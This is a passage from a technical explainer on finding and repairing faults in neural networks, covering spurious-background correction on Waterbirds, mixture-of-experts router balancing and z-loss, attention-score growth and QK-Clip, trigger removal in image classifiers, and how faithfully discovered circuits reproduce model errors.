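The repair made a very large difference, though Bai and colleagues checked it less thoroughly than the adder's engineer would. They inspected the attention patterns but didn't change the running sum during a run to see whether the answer changed too. They also don't report trying the penalty on other heads or with scrambled targets, so it is hard to say how much it mattered where they applied it.

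Other work suggests that guessing the location from the arithmetic would be risky. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a six-layer transformer that learned four-digit multiplication with no penalty after the researchers put a space between the digits. Three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right, while a single run without spaces got 1%. A space may help because it gives the model a position used only to prepare the next digit, but the researchers haven't yet ruled out simpler explanations, such as the extra positions providing more room for computation.

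They did test whether the model uses the information at those positions. For the fourth digit from the right, they copied in the activity at the preceding space from a problem with a different incoming carry. The digit changed as the new carry required in 95% to 100% of cases. The two problems had matching column sums, so the copied activity could represent either the carry or the full running sum. For the fifth digit, however, the carry appeared first at the neighbouring digit's space and only later at its own, so an engineer who checked only the fifth digit's own space would have missed it for most of the computation.

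### The background shortcut in Waterbirds

The bird classifier's fault came from its training data. It had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, as in Fel and colleagues' bird task, but in the usual version of the dataset, Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training pictures correctly and get all 240 mismatched ones wrong. Researchers, including Fel and colleagues, therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

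*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses two concept bottleneck models that find their concepts without human labels. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 visual concepts, and people can inspect each one by looking at the image patches that activate it most. The other, a post-hoc concept model, uses a pretrained image-and-text network to score how well a picture matches concepts such as "forest" or "hooked seabird beak". It relies on only about 10 to 30 of these concepts.

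Nobody had assigned these concepts roles in advance, so people had to decide which were relevant. Enouen and Galhotra trained each model from three random starts and asked six computer science graduate students, two per trained model, to mark concepts that were irrelevant to the kind of bird. On Waterbirds, the students' average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches but only 51.4% for the other model's words.

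The researchers then compared several repairs, including their own method, CBDebug, which changes the training data in two ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three random starts for the original models and across the six students' sessions for the repairs.

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc concept model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
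| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 |
| Remove, then retrain as usual | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 |
| ProtoPDebug penalty | 71.6 ± 1.9 | Not applicable |
| CBDebug, reweighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 55.6 ± 15.2 |
| CBDebug, altered pictures only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 11.4 |
| CBDebug, both | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |

### Why removing concepts wasn't enough

Removing a concept means setting its weights in the final layer to zero. This helped PIP-Net a little, probably because it had plenty of other concepts to use. The post-hoc model had far fewer, and its average worst-group accuracy nearly halved.

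A separate test on Waterbirds helps explain the drop. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), deleting the background concepts without retraining raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 percentage points, but lowered it by 53 points on waterbirds over water and by 23 points on waterbirds over land. The classifier had apparently relied on water to recognise waterbirds, and without that evidence it misclassified more of them as landbirds.

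Retraining lets the remaining weights adjust, but if the data stay the same, the background still predicts the label. Before the repair, the post-hoc model's five most important landbird concepts included "forest" and "tree". After removal and ordinary retraining, both were gone from the list, but "bamboo" had been added. The same thing happened in a test with cats and dogs, where the model stopped using "bookcase" as evidence for a cat and started using "bedroom". The students had correctly identified the faulty concepts, but training replaced them with other background concepts that also predicted the label.

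Ordinary retraining can work better if no such replacement is available. The Hoeffding study also retrained its models using only bird-related concepts, and worst-group performance improved by 6 to 13 points. Retraining this way requires someone to approve every concept in the list, which is more work than marking the bad ones a model currently uses. It also offers less protection in a model like PIP-Net, which can learn new visual concepts during retraining.

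### The ProtoPDebug penalty

ProtoPDebug tries to stop a removed concept from returning. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed it for networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples called prototypes. A person looks at the patches that activate each prototype and marks the ones that show something irrelevant. Retraining then adds the penalty

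(1 / number of classes) × Σ_y max act(p, f),

where the sum runs over the classes y, p is any prototype belonging to that class, f is any patch forbidden for it, and act(p, f) is high when the two are similar. The penalty therefore targets each class's strongest response to a forbidden patch. A second term rewards prototypes for continuing to respond to patches the person has approved.

This worked well on a planted shortcut. Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and put a coloured square in the training pictures of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test pictures had no squares. After a person marked one example of each square, the retrained network did as well as one trained without squares. A rival method didn't match this even when it was given a mask marking the relevant pixels in every training picture.

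Natural backgrounds were more difficult. In another test on five bird species, the network stopped using tree branches after a person marked them, but then started using a chain that appeared in pictures of the same species. The person accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. In a test on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, the network had learned to use marks left by the imaging process, and several rounds of corrections raised the score from 0.26 to 0.54.

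On Waterbirds, the penalty left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.6%. Water and land can appear as waves, sand, reeds or branches, unlike a coloured square, which always looks much the same, so a penalty on some of these features leaves the network able to use the others. The comparison may also be a little unfair to ProtoPDebug. Enouen and Galhotra's students gave feedback only once before retraining, but Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method for repeated rounds, and a person could have caught the replacement features in a later round.

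### How CBDebug changes the data

CBDebug uses the marked concepts to find which training pictures encourage the shortcut. It first records how strongly each marked concept responds to every picture. If the students marked "beach" and "forest", each picture gets a score for both, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

The next step gives more weight to pictures that contradict the shortcut. CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird labels among the pictures' concept scores, which breaks any link between bird and background. It then trains a small classifier to judge whether a combination of label and scores came from the shuffled copy or the original. If the classifier gives a probability η that it came from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

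u = η / (1 − η).

Pictures of waterbirds on land are rare in the original data but common in the shuffled copy, so their η is high and they count for more in training. The table shows the average weights for one student's choices. For comparison, the last column gives the weights that would make bird and background independent, calculated from the group sizes.

| Picture | Number | Average weight | Weight for full independence |
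|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights weaken the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. Originally, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds were on land. After reweighting, the shares are roughly 39% and 88%, whereas full independence would make both 74%. Some remaining correlation is perhaps to be expected, because the concept scores only estimate the true background.

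Because there are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, giving them very large weights could also make training unstable. CBDebug therefore alters some of the pictures with low weights too. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that activate the marked concepts, so a picture of a waterbird at sea might get a patch of bamboo. For the post-hoc model, it blends the picture with an image of a marked concept in a three-to-one ratio. The bird's label stays the same, so the background predicts the label less reliably.

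Enouen and Galhotra then retrained all of PIP-Net for half its original number of training passes, but only the final layer of the post-hoc model. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.4%, more than with either change to the data alone, and its average accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.7%. Bird features replaced two bamboo concepts among its six most active patch concepts. The post-hoc model's five most important landbird concepts were now all bird features, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body".

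The post-hoc results are much less certain. Worst-group accuracy doubled to 51.9%, but the standard deviation was 16.2 points. Altering the pictures alone achieved nothing, while reweighting alone had a higher average, 55.6%. The difference between the two averages is small compared with the spread, so the experiment doesn't show which version is better for this model. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that the model's results depend heavily on the random start. It does seem fairly dependable that accuracy improves, because they got 58.3% when the concepts were marked by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, instead of by the students.

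CBDebug also isn't the most accurate method on Waterbirds. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) gives worst-group accuracies of 86.0% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR, two methods that use labels for the unwanted feature, here the background. Neither provides concepts for a person to inspect. The comparison with CBDebug's 79.4% is rough because the underlying networks differ, but an engineer who already has background labels and cares only about accuracy should probably use one of these methods.

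### When to use a penalty and when to change the data

The multiplication data contained no misleading pattern. Every answer was correct, and no rule much simpler than multiplication would reproduce the middle digits, so a network that computed the running sum would have had a lower task loss. Training failed to find that solution until the penalty supplied an exact target for each digit. Once the network could compute the running sum, undoing the repair would have raised the task loss.

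In Waterbirds, the task loss favoured the shortcut. ProtoPDebug penalised the network for using some features without specifying what to use instead, and 95% of the training pictures still rewarded attention to the background. CBDebug reduced that reward. More pictures with the same proportion of matching backgrounds would therefore be unlikely to help, but a few hundred with mismatched backgrounds might.

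Changing the input format is sometimes an alternative to a penalty or new data. Adding spaces repaired most of the multiplication failures. Fel and colleagues' penalties worked even though the training data had no mismatched pictures, perhaps because the internal direction they penalised covers many kinds of land and water. Still, the researchers needed a few matched pairs of pictures to find that direction.

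Before choosing a repair, an engineer can train a small classifier on the suspected shortcut alone and see how well it predicts the training labels. If the classifier does about as well as the full network, as a background detector would on Waterbirds, a penalty will work only if it blocks every form of the shortcut. If the classifier does badly, as any simple rule for the middle digits of a product would, the engineer can focus on helping the network compute the right value.

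## Repairs in large-scale training: expert routers and attention scores

Bai and colleagues could calculate the correct running sum for every multiplication problem. In a large language model, engineers know the role of some parts but can't say what number a part should hold for a given word. They can often say what range of values is healthy, though, which is enough to find and repair some faults. Two well-documented cases involve the routers in mixture-of-experts models and the scores inside attention heads.

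### What a router does and how it fails

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many MLPs, called experts, in place of a single one. A router scores the experts for each token. The layer sends the token only to the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. This lets a model have many weights but use only a small fraction of them on each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its language model, describes a router that picks 8 of 384 experts. The model has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion per token.

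Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and guesses about them can be wrong. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found experts that mostly handled punctuation, verbs or proper names. They also looked in a multilingual model for experts that specialised in particular languages, a natural guess, but found none.

Engineers do know that every expert should get a reasonable share of the tokens. If a few experts get most of them, the others receive too little training to become useful. The imbalance also wastes time, because the experts usually sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. The task loss may not correct the imbalance. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) notes that in a common design the router gets a gradient only through the experts it selects. If the router never selects an expert, that expert is in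 the same position as the adder's carry unit, and more training text won't help it.

A router can also fail because its scores grow too large for the computer to store accurately.

### The load-balancing penalty

The standard remedy for overloaded experts is an auxiliary penalty,

penalty = N × Σ f_i P_i,

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. Suppose a router with four experts sends 70% of the tokens to the first.

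| Expert | Share of tokens, f | Average probability, P | f × P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.46, so the penalty is 4 × 0.46 = 1.84. If every share and probability were 0.25, the penalty would be 1.

The shares come from counting tokens, so they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. The penalty therefore acts through the probabilities. Its derivative with respect to P_i is N × f_i, which is 2.8 for the first expert and 0.4 for each of the others, so gradient descent moves probability away from the first expert.

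A low penalty doesn't prove that the load is balanced. Suppose a router with two experts gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on 90% of tokens, and 0 and 1 on the rest. If each token goes to the likelier expert, the first gets 90% of the tokens, but the penalty is only 0.93, lower than a perfectly balanced router's. The gradient still pushes the router toward balance, but an engineer should monitor the token counts as well as the penalty.

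*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the penalty serves two purposes that can conflict. It keeps experts in use, and it spreads work evenly across chips. The chips run fastest with equal loads, but the model may predict text better with unequal ones, so a large weight on the penalty can interfere with language modelling.

### The router z-loss

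For growing scores, Zoph and colleagues introduced a second penalty, the router z-loss. For a token with router scores x_1 to x_N, it is

z-loss = (log Σ e^(x_i))²,

averaged over all tokens. Four scores of 10 give (10 + log 4)² = 129.6, and four scores of 0 give (log 4)² = 1.9. The routing is identical in both cases, because a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. (A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.) For the same reason, the task loss has no gradient that would bring four scores of 10 back down together.

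Large scores are a problem because many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely the further a number is from zero. Zoph and colleagues give the example of ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. The format rounds 128.5 to 128, so the top option's probability falls from 0.142 to 0.091. If all eleven scores were 128 lower, the format would store them exactly.

ST-MoE argues that clipping large scores would not help, because clipping happens after the rounding error and is itself a kind of rounding. The z-loss instead trains the router to produce small scores.

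They compared it with five other ways to stabilise training. The models had 32 experts in every fourth MLP layer and trained on multilingual text for 20,000 steps. Quality is the average log-probability of the correct token, so values closer to zero are better.

| Change | Stable runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | −1.755 |
| Remove the gates in the MLPs | 3 of 3 | −1.849 |
| Remove learned multipliers after normalisation | 3 of 3 | −2.020 |
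| Add up to 1% noise to the router | 3 of 3 | −1.777 |
| Dropout | 3 of 3 | −1.822 |
| Limit each weight update tightly | 3 of 3 | −4.206 |
| Router z-loss, λ = 0.001 | 3 of 3 | −1.741 |

Every change seemed to stabilise training, but most made the model worse. Removing the gates lowered its quality by 0.094, slightly more than the 0.090 gained elsewhere in the same study by tripling the size of an ordinary model. The tight limit on updates prevented divergence by stopping most of the learning.

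The stability counts are weak evidence for any one method. If two thirds of unmodified runs are stable, three in a row will be stable by luck 30% of the time. The z-loss's small gain in quality is also within the variation between runs. *OLMoE* (2024) later provided more convincing evidence. It compared training with and without the z-loss at the same λ, and found that the z-loss reduced spikes in the loss and improved results on other tasks, but slowed training by about 2%.

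### Balancing the experts without a penalty

Wang, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek argued against the load-balancing penalty in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They trained models with penalty weights of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Small weights left the load badly unbalanced, while large ones balanced it but noticeably hurt language modelling. The penalty seemed bound to conflict with the task loss as long as both sent gradients to the same router.

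Their alternative gives each expert a bias b_i, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every batch, a simple rule updates the bias:

b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i).

After each batch, the rule lowers an overloaded expert's bias by u and raises an underused expert's bias by u. In the four-expert example with u = 0.001, the first expert's bias therefore falls by 0.002 per batch relative to the others. A token whose score for the first expert is 0.1 higher than for the second would switch after about 50 batches, if the imbalance lasted that long. The bias affects only the choice of experts. The weights for combining their outputs still come from the original scores, and the rule sends no gradient into the network.

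Wang, Gao and colleagues compared this with a penalty weight of 0.001. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The excess load is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds its fair share, averaged over layers.

| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Penalty | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion weights | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
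| 3 billion weights | Penalty | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion weights | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The change greatly improves load balance and slightly improves prediction. The paper also considers letting each expert choose a fixed number of tokens, which balances the load perfectly. But later tokens then compete with earlier ones for places, so an earlier token's routing can reveal information about the tokens that follow. In a model with nine layers and 16 experts, this leakage could amount to 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

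*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that relies mainly on biases, with u set to 0.001. The model also keeps a very weak penalty (weight 0.0001) against extreme imbalance within a single text.

The same report contains the best evidence in defense of penalties. In a smaller test, a penalty calculated separately for each text gave a validation loss of 2.258, while the bias method and a penalty calculated over a whole batch of texts both gave 2.253. The harm may therefore come from requiring balance within every text, which would spread a page of computer code over all the experts, including those better suited to other material. Wang, Gao and colleagues also calculated their penalty over single texts. Converted to losses, their perplexities for the smaller model differ by about 0.006, close to the 0.005 difference in this test, so the scope of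 the penalty could account for most of their gain in prediction.

In 2026, engineers were still using both approaches. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls the penalty the dominant method for large sparse models, but several other 2026 reports combine biases with weak penalties. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses biases, a penalty within each text with a weight of 0.001, and a router z-loss with a weight of 0.0001. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, lists the same three components with a z-loss weight of 0.00001, a hundredth of the value in ST-MoE.

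Biases can also cause problems. Beam's routing still became unstable late in training, and its engineers fixed this by gradually reducing u after an initial period. Wang, Gao and colleagues had seen a similar problem in their small models, where u = 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. At Beam's scale, even 0.001 was apparently too high. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule didn't keep the experts well balanced. The paper's replacement rule changes each bias in proportion to the imbalance, keeps the average bias at zero and limits the size of each bias.

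### Attention scores that keep growing

An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing two lists of numbers, a query from the first token and a key from the second:

score = (query · key) / √d,

where d is the length of each list. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If the scores get very large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token, and training can diverge.

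This happened during the training of an image model with 22 billion weights, according to *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Few researchers have the compute to repeat a failure at that size, but Wortsman and colleagues found that much smaller models fail in the same way if the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent, is high enough. This made it possible to test explanations with little compute.

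The attention scores still grew after the softmax was replaced with a function that treats each score separately, so the softmax wasn't the cause. Measurements then suggested that the queries and keys were getting larger, rather than pointing in more similar directions. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key weights makes it four times as large.

One experiment tested whether large attention scores do harm by themselves by forcing the scores in a model with 10 million weights to chosen sizes. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one with no attention or MLP layers. This is like setting the adder's carry by hand, except that the engineer sets the typical size of a value rather than its correct value for each input.

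The scores can also be used to predict divergence. Every run whose largest score exceeded 10,000 had diverged. Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest scores in models of increasing size and predicted that the largest score in a model with 4.8 billion weights would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model at that rate, it diverged.

The established remedy is to normalise the queries and keys, rescaling each list to a standard size before comparing them. For lists of 64 numbers, no score can then exceed √64 = 8, unless learned multipliers enlarge the lists again. With normalisation, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, the highest tested. Zoph and colleagues report that penalising attention scores with a z-loss also improved stability without hurting quality, but they give no figures.

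### Repairing the path instead of the source

Tracing a failure to the attention scores doesn't explain why they grew. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a collapse in GPT-2 small caused by rounding when attention's running totals were stored in bfloat16. All six runs collapsed within 1,400 steps. With the totals in a more precise format, neither of two runs had collapsed after 4,900 steps.

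They then left the fault in place and tested which path it damaged. For every batch, they calculated the gradients with and without the fault, and used the clean gradients for only one part of the network. They repeated this on four architectures.

| Part that received clean gradients | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Queries and keys | 0 of 8 |
| MLPs | 7 of 8 |

The eighth run with clean MLP gradients didn't collapse, but it got stuck at a much higher loss than any run with clean query and key gradients.

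The most surprising result came when Xie and colleagues moved the fault: they stored the attention totals precisely and instead rounded the gradients for the MLPs or for the values (the information that attention heads copy) to four bits. All four runs collapsed after the same growth in the query weights. Normalising the queries and keys prevented collapse in all four matching runs, even though the gradients were still rounded.

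Looking for the first wrong value would therefore have led an engineer to a different rounding error each time, and each would need its own repair. A single change to the queries and keys instead blocked the damage from every source tested. This works only for faults that can reach the queries and keys, so it would not help with an error after the last attention layer. The models were also small, with at most a few hundred million weights where sizes are given.

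Normalisation can stay off until a model needs it. Xie and colleagues built a controller that monitors the attention scores and switches on normalisation when they first cross a threshold. This prevented collapse in the runs they had set aside for the test, whereas cutting the learning rate at the same moment did not.

### Clipping individual heads in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI's engineers couldn't use normalisation for Kimi K2, because its attention design stores keys in a compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when the model is in use. They also trained the model with Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Muon lets a model learn more from the same amount of text but seems more likely to make attention scores grow out of control. In a trial model with 53 billion weights, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Capping the scores would not have stopped the queries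 and keys from growing.

So they clipped the weights. After each training step, their method, QK-Clip, takes the largest score S in each head and compares it with a threshold of 100. If S is larger, it calculates

γ = 100 / S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. If S is 400, then γ is 0.25, both sets of weights are halved, and the same comparison now gives 100. Some key weights in Kimi K2 serve all the heads at once. The method leaves those alone and multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ, so that clipping one head doesn't disturb the rest.

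Only 12.7% of the heads exceeded the threshold at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that none did, so clipping had no further effect. Kimi K2 finished training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. In the direct comparison, which used a model with 3 billion weights and a stricter threshold of 30, clipping made almost no difference to the loss. This is good evidence that clipping does little harm. The evidence that Kimi K2 needed clipping is less direct, because it comes from the 53-billion-weight trial.

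A fixed threshold won't suit every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the scores in an already trained model and found that a limit of 100 would have rescaled about 27 healthy heads. These heads are attention sinks, which need large scores to direct most of their attention to a token that carries little information. The paper instead set each head's limit at 1.1 times its largest score in the first ten steps of further training. The scores didn't grow in its experiments, and it concluded that clipping was unnecessary there. Normalising queries and keys can also make clipping unnecessary. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a model with 160 million weights and this normalisation showed no runaway growth under Muon.

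## What known structure adds over debugging an ordinary network

Most trained networks come with no list of expected intermediate values, but engineers can still repair some of them by editing their internals. Building a network around known parts requires extra labels or computing power, or lowers accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if it helps engineers find faults they would otherwise miss or fix faults with less damage. There is fairly good evidence that it helps engineers find faults, but much less evidence that it leads to better repairs.

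### Repairing networks whose parts have no assigned roles

Some faults can be detected without knowing what a part is meant to compute. *DeepLocalize*, a tool from 2021, records the values that pass between layers during training and checks them for numerical errors and suspicious trends. On 40 faulty models collected from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected 34 faults and located 21. The best debugging tool in Keras, a widely used programming library, detected 32 and located none. But the adder's carry unit would probably pass such checks, since 0.1 is a normal value and is wrong here only because the carry should be 1.

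In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) tried to infer what an inner layer should do from the inputs a network gets right. For each class of image, they looked for a pattern of neurons that are usually on or off when the network answers correctly. If a misclassified image breaks the pattern for its true class, their method changes a few weights to restore the pattern. In their worked example, one neuron is off for inputs the network classifies correctly but on for the misclassified one. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the neuron off and corrects the answer.

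A pattern inferred this way is a weak substitute for a known value. On average, the patterns held for only about 1,000 to 2,500 of the roughly 6,000 training images in a class. In one test, poisoned training data had taught a network to read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Restoring the patterns in an inner layer raised accuracy on these images by 1.81 percentage points. Repairing the last layer, where the correct outputs are known from the labels, raised that accuracy from 10.38% to 55.94%, but lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.11 points.

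Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, repaired networks without specifying what each neuron should compute. Their method, CARE, intervenes on each hidden neuron to measure its effect on a particular misbehaviour, then searches for better weights for the 10% of neurons with the largest effect. It reduced the success rate of hidden triggers like the white square from over 98% to under 1%.

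Researchers were still using CARE as a baseline in 2026, but a newer method, SHARPEN, is much faster. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired one image classifier in about 181 seconds, whereas CARE took over 39,000. On another, they reduced the triggers' success rate by 98.73% on average, with a 0.95% loss of accuracy. However, to find the faulty neurons in these tests, they compared the network with a clean copy from before the attack, which supplied the expected values. An engineer who had such a copy could go back to using it instead of repairing the network.

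Without expected values, it is easy to mistake an important part for a faulty one. Holding the adder's units digit at 0 makes 99 of its 100 answers wrong, while holding its carry at 0 makes only 45 wrong. Ranking parts by the number of errors they cause when held at 0 would therefore put the units path first, even though it works correctly. CARE is more selective because it measures a specific misbehaviour, but a neuron that only passes on a wrong value can still rank as high as the one that produced it.

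### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

Another option is to recover the structure after training by searching for a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the models they are meant to explain.

The main test used the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where the model should continue "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier in the sentence. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The test covered the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand and three circuits that automatic methods had found. With averages replacing the activity outside each circuit, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

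The table also shows what happened when the replacement values came from another sentence, one with three different names.

| Circuit | Errors matched, averages | Errors matched, other sentence | Correct choices matched, other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15.2% | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| ACDC, which removes connections one at a time | 11.8% | 24.8% | 91.5% |
| EAP-IG, which ranks connections using gradients | 41.7% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
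| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 11.4% | 17.6% | 93.7% |

There are only two names to choose from, so when a circuit doesn't reproduce one of the full model's errors, it gives the right answer. With averages, the manual circuit was correct on about 85% of the sentences that the full model got wrong. Because errors are so rare, it still agreed with the model on about 98.8% of all sentences, and anyone who looked only at that figure would miss its failure to reproduce most of the model's errors.

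A correct adder matches all 76 of the faulty adder's right answers and none of its 24 wrong ones. It shows the engineer what the faulty adder should do, so any difference between the two points to the fault. But it would be misleading as a description of what the faulty adder actually does, because it contains a working carry unit. When the structure is known, the engineer already has a statement of what the network should do and can read the network's values to find out what it actually does. A circuit recovered from an ordinary network has to describe the network's actual behavior. If the error disappears when the engineer runs the circuit alone, the circuit can't explain the error by itself.

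Zhang and colleagues considered whether the circuits missed errors only because the search had seen so few. When they gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit matched 37.0% of errors, up from 9.3%, but its match on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a test with science questions, errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the errors.

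Another possibility is that the model tends to make errors when it chooses by a narrow margin, and any small disturbance can change such a choice. This explains some of the gap on the science questions. In one test, a circuit matched 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of the correct answers that the model had chosen by similarly narrow margins. But on the name task, every circuit in the table still matched correct choices better than errors after the researchers accounted for the margins.

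A circuit can match a model's errors about as often as its correct choices. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, one circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices, though it still disagreed with the model about a third of the time.

### What the manual circuit had left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would make the manual circuit reproduce the model errors it had missed. They allowed each head to be active only at particular positions in the sentence, such as the last word or the repeated name, and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, the expanded circuit matched 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and 98.93% of its correct choices, down slightly from 99.34%.

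Adding heads of any kind might have had a similar effect, so the controls included random additions with the same structure. These matched between 17% and 41% of the errors. Simply shifting the scores towards the repeated name matched 20%.

The additions recovered 137 errors, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for example, the added heads carried information about "bone" to the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. Replacing only this information with the equivalent for "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Holding the steering heads' output fixed during the replacement eliminated 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. It isn't clear which property of the object matters.

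They also copied the altered steering signal into the original manual circuit. Its name movers, the heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence, then copied the wrong one in 120 of the 137 cases. An engineer who trusted the manual circuit might have retrained the name movers when the fault was in the signal they received, much like retraining the adder's tens path because its total is wrong.

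An incomplete circuit can still be useful if the engineer treats it as a working version of the model. Comparing its values with the full model's on a failing sentence can show where influence from outside the circuit enters. But this case study covers one circuit for one simple task, and the circuit still didn't match a quarter of the errors after the additions. Matching an error also doesn't prove that the circuit produces it the same way the model does.

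Better search methods may not be enough to find better circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by largely the same team, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The usual score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, it ranked the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers above the other. This happens partly because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Restoring selected signals from the full model reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected pairs that the score had ranked wrongly.

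Known structure gives the engineer a mechanism to compare the circuit with. It doesn't make this score reliable, because the same mistake occurred in small models whose mechanisms were known in advance.

### Ordinary models repaired from the inside

Researchers have also found and corrected errors in ordinary language models. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in October 2025. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to give the same output using a small number of active units, called features, that are easier to interpret.

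Researchers asked the model to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. A classifier trained on the pattern of influences between features flagged the second step as wrong. The researchers traced the problem to one unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from that point, the model added 7 to get 21 and multiplied to get 147, the right answer.

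This is a complete diagnosis of one error, and Zhao and colleagues also corrected another by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They describe the result as a proof of concept, not a general solution. Permanently switching off a multiplication feature could easily harm calculations that need it. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. On arithmetic, it gave a random wrong step a higher suspicion score than a random right one 92% of the time. A classifier trained on arithmetic did so only 57% of the time on word problems, where guessing would give 50%.

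The arithmetic example was also easier to check than many failures, because the model wrote down its intermediate values and anyone can work out from the task what they should have been. This was possible even though the model's internal parts had no assigned roles.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) also started from written solutions. They had models produce a right and a wrong solution to the same maths problem, then looked for the word that decided the outcome. In a problem about a school class, the text "6 girls were absent, but" led to the right answer if the next word was "the" and to a wrong answer if it was "no". The researchers then found the attention heads and neurons that most favoured the better word when their output was doubled, and trained only those.

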